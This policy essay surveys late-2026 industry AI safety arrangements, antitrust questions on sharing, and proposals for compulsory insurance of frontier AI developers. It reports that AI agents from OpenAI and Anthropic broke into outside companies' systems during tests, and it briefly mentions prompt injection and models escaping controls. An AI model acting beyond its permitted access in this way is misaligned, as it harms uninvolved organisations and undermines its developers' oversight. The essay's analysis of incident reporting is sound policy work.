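In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

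Most of what the public knows about the plan comes from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information, a technology news site, for its article *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By early December, there was no sign that the body had started work.

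Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives more details of the same report. The authority would write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, set qualifications for outside auditors, and define what the companies' voluntary safety promises mean in practice. It would also support organisations that test models before release. The working group was still debating whether the authority should run tests itself, because some members thought the government's testing centre lacked the resources.

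Membership could be expensive. Hassabis wrote that the body's funding would mostly come from industry and "would need to be substantial" to hire excellent researchers and pay for large amounts of computing. The money would fund testing and would not compensate anyone after an accident.

The companies originally wanted the federal government to oversee the authority. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House had told the companies to reach an industry consensus first.

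Without government involvement, the authority would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally can't do business in the United States unless it belongs to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate, also had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. An AI developer could ignore the new authority and keep selling its models. The three companies might still make membership valuable, for example by persuading large customers to buy only from developers the authority had approved, but they haven't said what enforcement powers the authority would have.

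### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess whether they worked, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. AP notes that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

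Administration officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House statement that Reuters reported. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire its auditor, and announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for these controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

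Outsiders will see whether each company announces its process on time. They may learn little else, because none of the reported steps requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or warn its rivals. The accord could still improve reporting indirectly, since an auditor reading a developer's logs might notice incidents that the engineers, like many hospital staff, hadn't recognised as worth reporting.

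Companies may also lose interest when the government changes. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded several companies to sign voluntary commitments that included progress on information sharing, and others joined later. After Trump won the 2024 election, the news site FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). This suggests that some companies didn't want to publicly renew their commitments under a president who hadn't asked for them, though declining to comment doesn't mean that a company broke them.

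### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting organised by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and cases where people might lose control of an AI system. They will also study whether to create a new international mechanism for such warnings and reports, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

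Developers promised to publish the known risks of their systems, let independent experts test those systems, and build in ways to shut them down. The signatories will put non-sensitive test results in a public collection. If developers follow through, outsiders should find this promise easier to check than the promises about incidents, because a missing test result is visible, unlike most missing incident reports.

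Governments also promised to set up secure channels through which whistleblowers can report serious risks without fear of retaliation. The same channels could collect reports of near misses directly from staff, as NASA does from pilots. Governments promised, too, to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. That would help insurers, who find it hard to price a policy when they don't know what a court might order the customer to pay.

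Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's statement included no timetable and no penalties for companies that break their promises.

### Who joined and who stayed out

The table shows which of the larger AI companies belong to each arrangement. Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, is included because it signed the White House accord.

| Company | Forum agreement | Standards Authority (planned) | White House accord | Paris call |
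|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No | No | Yes |

The other companies that signed the Paris call are Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). No Chinese developer belongs to any of the four.

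A "No" can mean that a company couldn't join, rather than that it refused. Mistral and Cohere couldn't use the Forum's agreement because they weren't members, although the Forum said in February 2026 that it planned to try sharing with other frontier companies. Microsoft and Amazon may not have been invited to sign the White House accord.

Meta has given the clearest reason for staying out of an arrangement. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected calls for the industry to coordinate on safety standards, and the company argues that each developer should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). This fits Meta's other choices fairly well, since companies set their own controls and pick their own auditors under the White House accord, and decide what to share under the Forum's agreement.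 By contrast, the Standards Authority would let an outside body dominated by Meta's competitors tell companies how to test their models.

Google's decision not to sign the Paris call is harder to explain. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reports that Google and Meta stayed out but gives no reason. Google can't object to common standards in general, because one of its own executives proposed a standards authority. It may have preferred an American scheme, and the US government didn't sign either, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are also American and did sign.

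xAI's position is also unclear. Its founder, Elon Musk, publicly supported calls to slow AI development, but the Future of Life Institute found no visible evidence in late 2025 that the company systematically shared information about incidents with others in the industry. It has since signed the accord, which wouldn't require it to do so.

Anthropic and OpenAI belong to all four arrangements. They may be unusually worried about accidents, or they may expect regulation and want to influence it. Membership has also placed little burden on them so far. None of the arrangements has yet obliged a company to disclose an incident it wanted to hide, so membership doesn't show which developers are careful, just as it didn't show which companies were careful in the early years of Responsible Care.

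### Two disclosures in July 2026

The events of July 2026 are a better guide than signatures to what developers will disclose. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day.

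OpenAI took a week to find out about the attack. It disclosed the attack quickly once it knew, but the victim had spoken publicly first. OpenAI's announcement said that it had deliberately left some safeguards off during the test, an embarrassing detail that outsiders would have struggled to discover. Reuters later reported that the agent had also broken into a system belonging to a customer of Modal, another technology company.

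On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The first break-in happened in April, according to the Anadolu Agency report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

If Anthropic knew about the break-ins in April, it went a long time without telling rivals who could have learned from them. An earlier report might have led OpenAI to check its own tests more carefully before July. If Anthropic learned of the break-ins only in late July, it reported about as promptly as OpenAI did, and the problem was poor monitoring, which making reporting easier wouldn't fix.

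Anthropic announced break-ins by its models nine days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. The timing may be a coincidence, but OpenAI's announcement gave every other developer a reason to check its own logs. It also made an admission less embarrassing, because Anthropic would not be the only developer whose models had hacked someone. If OpenAI's disclosure did prompt Anthropic's, then one company's disclosure can lead to others, and a scheme's first few reports may be the hardest to get.

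### What disclosure cost, and what silence would have cost

Both companies stopped some of their work after the incidents. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

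These pauses were expensive, but the expense didn't really come from disclosure, because a company that took the incidents seriously would have had to stop and fix its tests even if it had told nobody. Disclosure may have made the pauses longer, since outsiders were now watching, but nobody has measured that.

Political attention is a clearer drawback of disclosure. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in in September (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, they signalled that they would investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Two bills on frontier AI security also appeared within days of OpenAI's announcement, but their sponsors had probably been drafting them for some time.

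An inquiry into how companies disclose incidents could make them more open or less open. If senators mainly question the companies that came forward, other developers will learn to keep quiet. Asking every developer for its records, including those that have reported nothing, would make silence riskier. The incoming committee chairs could do a good deal for voluntary reporting by starting with the companies that haven't reported.

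Anthropic seems to have suffered little commercial harm, judging by the strong demand for its shares only months after it admitted that its models had hacked three other companies. Investors may have cared more about its revenue, or may have been reassured that it had found the problem itself.

Silence would have been risky for OpenAI. Suppose admitting a break-in costs a developer $20 million in legal bills and lost business, while exposure by someone else costs it $100 million. Silence is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is below one in five. By 21 July, Hugging Face had publicly announced the attack and was investigating it, so the chance of someone tracing it to OpenAI was probably much higher.

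The same developer would stay silent about a near miss that only its own engineers had seen. If the chance of exposure were 1 in 50, silence would cost $2 million on average, and disclosure might still cost several times as much. The July cases therefore show that developers will admit to an attack on another company when the victim has evidence of it. They provide very little evidence about whether developers report near misses, which the Forum's agreement and the planned authority would most need to collect.

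The White House accord may give directors a more personal reason for caution. In the Hindustan Times reprint, David Sacks suggested that insurers could sometimes use internally reported safety issues to deny directors' and officers' cover, which protects executives from personal liability. He appears to have had this accord in mind.

Suppose an engineer warns in March that a monitoring system is unreliable, the board committee reads the warning in April, and an accident in June leads shareholders to sue. The warning proves that the directors knew, and if the insurer refuses to pay, they may have to pay themselves. Sacks thinks this risk would make them fix the monitoring in April. It might also make them prefer an internal team that writes vague reports. Insurers could reduce this second risk by denying cover only when directors had ignored a warning, and by promising to pay when they had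 acted on it promptly.

### Whether sharing needs an exemption from antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, such as by fixing prices or limiting output. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a narrow waiver so that rival developers can coordinate on safety without being accused of collusion, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

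Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill with a similar aim on 23 July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would let AI companies share information about certain dangers from frontier models. According to NDTV Profit, these are loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Google endorsed the bill in a statement released by Senator Banks's office (2026), saying it would give the industry "clear rules of the road".

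The campaign group Encode AI supports the bill for a different reason. Its co-director, Sunny Gandhi, argued in a release from Senator Schiff's office (2026) that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". Removing that excuse would help even if antitrust law had never stopped anyone from sharing.

OpenAI doesn't think it needs a waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks without one. The three companies are planning a standards body together but disagree about whether they need Congress's permission to cooperate. The Forum's members have been sharing information since March 2025, and the Forum says its arrangements comply with antitrust law, which partly supports OpenAI's view.

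Antitrust officials are also sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one. He thinks AI companies want barriers that would protect them from challengers, which he called "moat digging". Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety and has offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, also sees no need for an exemption, according to Mondaq.

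The two sides are partly talking about different activities. Mondaq distinguishes sharing technical information, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, from agreeing on when to release models or how fast to develop them. An agreement to delay products looks much more like cartel behavior. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Representative Bob Latta of Ohio proposed the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which would cover companies that coordinate delays as well as those that exchange information.

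OpenAI is probably right that a scheme for sharing incident reports needs no exemption, but developers would be unwise to agree to a joint pause in training without legal protection. A reporting scheme would be safer from legal challenge if members shared reports about faults but each decided alone whether to delay a model.

Developers might still want more certainty about ordinary sharing. The Justice Department has reportedly considered new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a specific plan in advance. But guidance only describes what federal agencies intend to do. State authorities and private companies can still sue, and under American law a private plaintiff that wins can recover three times its losses. Suppose that each year, sharing reports is worth $2 million to a developer but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a lawsuit over $1 billion in losses. With triple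 damages, the expected cost is $3 million a year, so the developer would stay out even though it would be very unlikely to lose such a case.

The Banks–Schiff bill had not become law by early December. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. NDTV Profit's source also said in September that the proposal was part of that bill. The Senate hadn't begun debating its version by late November, and it isn't clear whether the exemption will survive.

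### The charge of a cartel

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs safeguards but questioned, in remarks quoted by AFP, "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

Gomez's concern is reasonable, even though he would benefit from weaker rivals. If the Standards Authority required tests that cost every developer $50 million a year, the expense would be minor for Anthropic but equal to about half of Cohere's 2025 revenue. The three founding companies could harm smaller competitors without intending to, by choosing tests that made sense for companies like themselves.

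Cohere signed the Paris call, in which developers promise to let independent experts test their models, so its complaint doesn't seem to be an excuse to avoid testing altogether. The Standards Authority could address much of that complaint by admitting any developer on the same terms, charging fees in proportion to revenue, and requiring the most expensive tests only for the most capable models. It could also give smaller developers and independent experts enough votes to block rules that mainly exclude them.

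Exclusion affects safety as well as competition. A jailbreak that works on OpenAI's model may also work on Cohere's or Mistral's, and an attacker who finds the largest developers well defended can try the others. The Forum's plan to share information with nonmembers would help if it included urgent warnings. Nonmembers would then have one less reason to join, but their customers would be safer.

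## Whether insurance should be compulsory for frontier developers

None of the agreements that frontier developers had joined by late 2026 commits them to paying anyone after an accident. By contrast, the Price-Anderson Act has required American nuclear operators to insure against harm to the public since 1957, and to help pay for one another's accidents since 1975. Several proposals for compulsory AI insurance borrow from this law.

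### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Suppose an accident at a nuclear plant does $10 billion of damage to people and property nearby. The plant's insurer pays the first $500 million. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, including the damaged one, then split the other $9.5 billion equally, at $100 million per reactor.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current limits. After one accident, an owner can owe at most about $158 million per reactor, or $165.9 million with a surcharge. Together with the insurance, these payments would provide about $16.3 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. If the accident did $30 billion of damage, Congress would have to decide whether to pay the other $13.7 billion, and the act doesn't provide a source for the money.

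Owners can also spread out their payments. They owe at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so the $100 million in the example would take just over four years to pay. According to the policy wording in the eCFR, the federal government's online collection of regulations, this second layer pays out the premiums owners have actually paid, plus any backup contribution from insurers. Victims therefore bear some of the risk that an owner can't pay.

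The first $500 million comes from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a joint underwriting association and the only group that sells this cover. Owners of single-reactor sites paid an average of about $1.1 million for it in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. ANI employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants, and their findings affect the premium.

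American Nuclear Insurers' *About ANI* explains why one association covers the whole industry. Ordinary insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents, so an insurer doesn't have to worry that a single accident will bring claims on thousands of homes, cars and businesses at once. The insurer can therefore safely commit more money to the association.

The act also makes it easier for victims to sue. Reactor owners take on all the liability for damages that courts award to the public, so victims know whom to sue. After a severe release, owners must also give up most of their legal defences, which leaves victims with less to prove.

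The largest payout so far followed the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. Claims and legal costs eventually reached about $71 million, well below the $140 million of private insurance then available. There is good evidence that the scheme pays small claims quickly. No accident has ever used the second layer, so there is no evidence on whether owners would pay billions for someone else's accident.

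### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics say the cap subsidises nuclear power because operators don't have to insure against damage above it. The Congressional Budget Office defines the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for cover up to the cap, and in 2008 it judged the subsidy small. Grist cites a much higher federal estimate of roughly $30 million per reactor per year, in 1991 dollars. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a pro-nuclear blog post, quotes the economist Geoffrey Rothwell as concluding that the industry has received no direct subsidy.

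This dispute is partly about words and partly about how likely a very large accident is. The government has never had to pay a claim above the cap, but a promise to pay can be valuable before anyone uses it, just as an insurance policy can. If damages from a very large accident exceed the cap by $50 billion on average, the cap saves a reactor's owner $50,000 a year in expected damages when the annual chance of such an accident is 1 in 1 million, and $5 million when it is 1 in 10,000. A liability cap for AI developers would start the same argument, with far less evidence about the probabilities.

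The economist Anthony Heyes, writing for the free-market Cato Institute, objects that the act has largely relieved individual operators of liability for damage outside their plants, leaving regulation to control the risk. In the United States the NRC licenses every reactor and can close it. A country that copied the insurance scheme for AI without a comparable regulator would lack the oversight that the American system relies on.

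### Why developers might need a mandate

The case for compulsory AI insurance rests on four claims: developers buy too little cover when it is voluntary, the safest ones would leave a voluntary pool, victims of a large accident would go uncompensated, and insurers would make developers safer.

Developers have reasons to buy too little insurance. A developer whose assets are worth less than the damage it might cause won't want to pay for cover that mostly benefits its victims. Trout (2024) adds that a premium turns a distant, uncertain loss into a definite bill, which even an overconfident chief executive has to pay.

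But a rich developer may be right not to buy insurance. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rules out frontier developers as customers because they are large enough to do without insurance and know much more about the risk than an insurer would. If the law made Anthropic buy a $2 billion policy for $200 million a year, victims would be no better off, because the company could easily pay a $2 billion claim itself. The premium would also be little more than a day's revenue, which may not be enough to make the company more careful. Low demand is a better reason to require insurance from poorer developers, or to require much larger policies than anyone now sells.

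A mandate would stop safe firms from leaving the pool, though it is less clear that they would leave without one, since they may not know they are safer. Compulsion also removes a careful developer's freedom to buy cover elsewhere or go without, which is its best protection against an insurer that overcharges. This matters because there might be only one insurer willing to cover AI catastrophes. Trout suggests that the government could regulate premiums, or that developers could own the insurer.

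The worry that victims would go unpaid is most convincing for companies such as Cohere and Mistral, which couldn't pay for a large accident. But liability insurance pays only if the developer is legally responsible. If a terrorist used a model to design a virus, a court might hold only the terrorist liable, in which case even a $2 billion policy would pay the victims nothing.

Trout would change the law so that developers pay for catastrophes and certain near-catastrophes without proof of fault, nobody else can be sued, and a cap limits the total. He would set the cap well above what developers could afford, but doubts that raising it much beyond about $200 billion would make them more careful. A $200 billion cap would leave the victims of a $1 trillion disaster $800 billion short, though without a cap the developer would probably go bankrupt long before paying the full $1 trillion.

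If compensation were the only aim, the law could accept cash in the bank or a guarantee instead of insurance, as the oil-pollution treaties do for tankers. Making rich developers buy insurance is worthwhile only if the insurer also helps prevent accidents.

### Can insurers make developers safer?

Insurers have sometimes reduced harm. Trout cites studies in which insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have made serious pollution less common, while insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms less careful. People in the industry also told him that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million, probably because one bad claim on such a policy can ruin an insurer's annual results.

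*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, a Transformer article that Trout co-wrote, cites the American car insurers' safety institute, which lobbied for airbags. The article says the institute's work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. The institute began only in 1959, so it can't explain the earlier part of the fall, and governments and manufacturers also improved roads and cars.

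Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, are much more doubtful. They draw on cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). As Trout presents their case, insurers will find it very hard to compare the risks of different AI developers, so they will base premiums mainly on things that are easy to check, such as the size of a company's operations and the industries that use its products.

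Suppose two developers each have $20 billion in revenue, and one spends $500 million a year on precautions that halve its risk. If the insurer can't measure the difference, it will charge both the same premium. The careful developer might do better to spend the money on lawyers, because a liability insurer saves money whenever a customer avoids paying damages, whether or not anyone was harmed. Trout accepts that cyber insurers have sometimes relied on legal manoeuvres. Vaguer accident reports, for example, would make lawsuits easier for the developer to win and the next accident more likely.

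Schwarcz and Wolff also expect insurers to exclude so many harms that the policies would cover little. A mandate could ban those exclusions, but insurers would still have to work out what to charge.

Trout replies that insurers don't need accurate prices to be useful. They can refuse to cover a company until it adopts a particular precaution, as cyber insurers do when they require two-factor authentication. Even a crude premium that rises with the scale of a company's operations gives the company a reason to expand more slowly, though not to take more care. He adds that a government agency would have the same trouble measuring the risk, because most of the experts work for the developers.

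Trout also thinks that cyber insurers have priced disasters fairly well. In 2017 two large cyberattacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but claims came to only 32.4% of American cyber insurers' premiums that year. The figure rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes to the pandemic, and later fell.

According to these figures, cyber insurers made money, but their customers didn't necessarily become safer. Trout notes that most cyber policies have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe. Those restrictions may partly explain the good results, and a mandate to insure against AI catastrophes would have to remove them. Trout also acknowledges that insurers have done badly with dangers they hadn't considered at all, such as terrorism on the scale of September 2001 and long pandemic lockdowns.

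The reply about required precautions is better, but it works only if insurers know which precautions help. They could require two-step logins, which are cheap, easy to check and well tested. They could also require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. It would be much harder for them to specify what a developer must do to stop a future model from escaping its controls.

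If the main benefit of compulsory insurance is that insurers inspect developers, a law could require safety audits instead. An insurer has more incentive than an auditor to inspect carefully, because it loses money when it misses something. But an insurer that can't judge the risk will charge more to protect itself, and having money at stake won't improve its inspections.

### Trout's two mandates

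In his 2025 article, Trout contrasts a mandate that he thinks would achieve very little with one that he supports.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and companies that use AI | The few developers at the frontier |
| What they insure against | Many kinds of harm, most of them small | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
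| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers can't exclude the named catastrophes |
| Who can provide cover | Almost any insurer, including a captive | A financially strong insurer or mutual, but not a pure captive |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects several insurers to compete for customers. They would offer small policies, exclude catastrophes and set prices by waiting to see what claims came in. The largest developers would use their captives (insurers they own) and carry on as before.

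The narrow mandate would name the disasters that a policy must cover, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, or harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But nobody sells such a policy. Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. At those rates, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, compared with about $1.1 million for a nuclear plant. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

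Allen reports that generative AI fails three of the nine tests that insurers use to decide whether they can cover a risk, and meets five more only with difficulty. GovAI thinks that policies worth billions are achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates.

Trout would address the shortage by giving developers a choice. They could form a mutual and keep any surplus. If they failed to agree, regulators would set up a joint underwriting association and require insurers to take part, and developers would pay its higher premiums. Trout hopes the threat of the association would push developers into the mutual, which could borrow their engineers and fund safety research.

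If six developers shared a $2 billion claim equally, each would pay about $333 million, which a rich company could manage. But the required cover is too small to have paid for all the insured losses from NotPetya, and most of the catastrophes that Trout wants covered could easily do far more damage.

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is weak evidence that regulators could make unwilling insurers cover AI, though Trout cites it as an example of how governments can force insurers to cover a new technology. ANI says it was founded in 1956, a year before the Price-Anderson Act, and describes itself as voluntary. Its members may have expected a law, and the liability cap that followed limited what they could lose.

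A single insurer might also have a reason to discourage new safety measures. In negligence cases, courts often compare a firm's conduct with normal practice in its industry. If most developers adopted a new safety test, those that hadn't would be easier to sue, and the same insurer would pay their claims. Trout would avoid this by making developers liable whether or not they were negligent, so that the insurer could save money only by preventing accidents.

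Compulsory insurance would create some moral hazard, but mainly at poorer companies. A developer with $130 billion in the bank and a $2 billion policy would still pay $48 billion after a $50 billion accident, so it would have nearly as much reason to prevent one as before. A developer with $1 billion could lose everything in a $2 billion accident if it were uninsured, but with the same policy it would lose only its deductible. Inspections by the insurer would have to replace the risk of bankruptcy as that developer's reason to be careful.

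Trout works for an AI insurance startup, which would probably gain if more developers had to buy cover. He says in his LawAI post that he completed the research before joining and that the company didn't fund it. His preferred mandate would give most of the business to a mutual or an association rather than to startups, though startups could sell their services to either.

### Making developers pay for a failed rival

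*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making developers cover damages that another developer cannot pay, without first requiring them to buy insurance. If a court ordered a developer to pay $50 billion and it could pay only $10 billion, the other developers would owe the remaining $40 billion, divided according to how risky each one was. A developer with 30% of those developers' combined risk would pay $12 billion.

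Friedman models this shared liability on the state guaranty associations for failed insurers. It would start only when a claim exceeded both the developer's private insurance and its own funds. Friedman hopes that developers who shared the liability would monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards. They could also form a mutual to spread the cost.

This design keeps moral hazard low, because a developer loses everything it has before its rivals pay anything. But Friedman worries that this could bankrupt a company on the verge of an important safety breakthrough. He considers starting the shared payments earlier, perhaps as loans. However, almost any failing developer could claim to be close to a breakthrough, and the official deciding would come under enormous pressure to save it.

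The formula Friedman suggests for dividing the bill is also a problem, because computing power, model size and AI revenue mostly measure how big a developer is. A company that doubled its safety staff and changed nothing else would still pay the same share, though it could pay less by shrinking. Adding results from independent audits would help, provided the audits could distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

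A very large bill for one developer's disaster could bankrupt others in the pool. If a developer owed $4 billion for a rival's disaster but had only $3 billion, it would fail too, and someone else would have to pay the remaining $1 billion. Price-Anderson reduces this danger by limiting what each reactor owner pays per accident and per year. An AI law could set similar limits, but victims would then wait longer or receive less.

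Developers might also find it hard to act on what they learned about a rival. They could complain about a careless company or refuse to share tools with it, but they could not make it stop training a model. And if courts rarely held developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges, they would have little reason to watch one another.

### Three layers of cover

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of coverage. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb regular losses, and the federal government would reinsure catastrophes. To qualify, developers would have to meet safety requirements that could change with the technology.

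Suppose mistakes by AI agents lead to 200 claims a year across the industry, each for $5 million. The pool would cover these fairly predictable losses, which total $1 billion a year. If an AI-assisted attack on the power grid then did $60 billion of damage, private policies would pay up to their limits and federal reinsurance would cover most of the rest.

This is nearly the reverse of the nuclear scheme, in which private insurance pays for ordinary accidents and the industry shares the cost of very large ones. Developers have the least need to pool predictable losses. Still, the pool's managers would see enough claims to learn which developers were careless, as the managers of some lawyers' mutuals do. But developers would have little money at stake in one another's worst accidents, because the government would pay for most of them.

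Federal reinsurance would also need a sensible price. If the government charged $10 million for cover that should cost $100 million, taxpayers would subsidise the industry by $90 million, and private insurers would have less reason to inspect developers. FDD (2025), a report from an American think tank, claims that the government could reinsure cyber risks without risk to taxpayers. That is plausible only if the government can recover what it pays, for example through a later levy on the industry. Even then, it might hesitate to impose a large levy on developers just after a disaster.

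### What happens to smaller developers

At the prices Trout heard from insurers, $2 billion of cover would cost between $120 million and $200 million a year, more than Cohere's 2025 revenue of about $100 million. Friedman's proposal could be just as harsh, since a company with a 1% share of the $40 billion bill above would owe $400 million for an accident it had nothing to do with. Investors might reasonably avoid a startup with such a liability.

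Trout's mandate applies only to developers at the frontier, and he suggests that smaller ones could carry less cover. He would also ban captive insurers, partly to protect these smaller developers. If the largest companies could meet the requirement through their own captives, no insurer would want to sell smaller rivals the policies they needed.

Price-Anderson already requires less of small reactors. Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts don't contribute to the second layer and need at most $74 million of insurance. Their total liability is capped at $560 million, and the federal government pays for damage between the two amounts. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, which a single $74 million policy would cover. The plant could produce 462 megawatts without its owner owing anything for accidents at other plants.

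If the law set a similar threshold for AI developers based on computing power, a company could avoid the requirement by training a model just below it. Friedman makes the related point that a rule based on model size soon becomes outdated as smaller models become more dangerous. A small developer might also cause as much harm as a large one but have far less money to pay for it. Lighter requirements would help it compete, but its victims would then need help from the government.

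### Losses too large for any pool

Friedman compares AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If six developers each promised $5 billion, the combined $30 billion would cover about a quarter of Katrina's damage and 0.2% of the pandemic's cost.

Nuclear schemes have the same weakness. Media reports put the damage to the public from the Fukushima accident above $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for a similar accident, with three reactors releasing radiation, would be $47.8 billion. European arrangements provide much less. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes three layers under the Paris Convention: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned, and €300 million from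 the member states together. It argues that only governments can reliably pay once claims exceed what private insurers can afford.

The risk of AI accidents may be especially hard to pool because so many companies use the same models. Over 80% of AI deployments depend on just three providers, according to GovAI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products, concludes that this dependence requires more than ordinary liability insurance. According to the paper, a serious failure at a major provider that caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market would disprove this conclusion.

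A government that expects to pay for the worst disasters should say so beforehand and charge developers for the protection. Otherwise it will probably pay anyway, without having collected premiums or imposed safety conditions. But no scheme can compensate people for a catastrophe that kills most of them or destroys the economy that would have paid the claims. Compulsory insurance is useful against such risks only if it makes the catastrophe less likely.

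### Legal benefits instead of compulsion

Lawmakers could reward developers for buying insurance instead of requiring it. Suppose a policy costs $200 million a year and a developer thinks it is worth $50 million. The developer will buy it only if the reward is worth more than $150 million a year, so a faster permit or a favourable mention in a government report won't be enough.

A liability cap could persuade a rich company to buy insurance voluntarily. If the law limited an insured developer's liability to $20 billion, a company with $130 billion would no longer have to fear losing the other $110 billion. The same cap would be worthless to a company with $1 billion, because bankruptcy already limits its loss to $1 billion. The cap would therefore attract only the developers best able to compensate their victims. It would also give them less reason to prevent the largest accidents.

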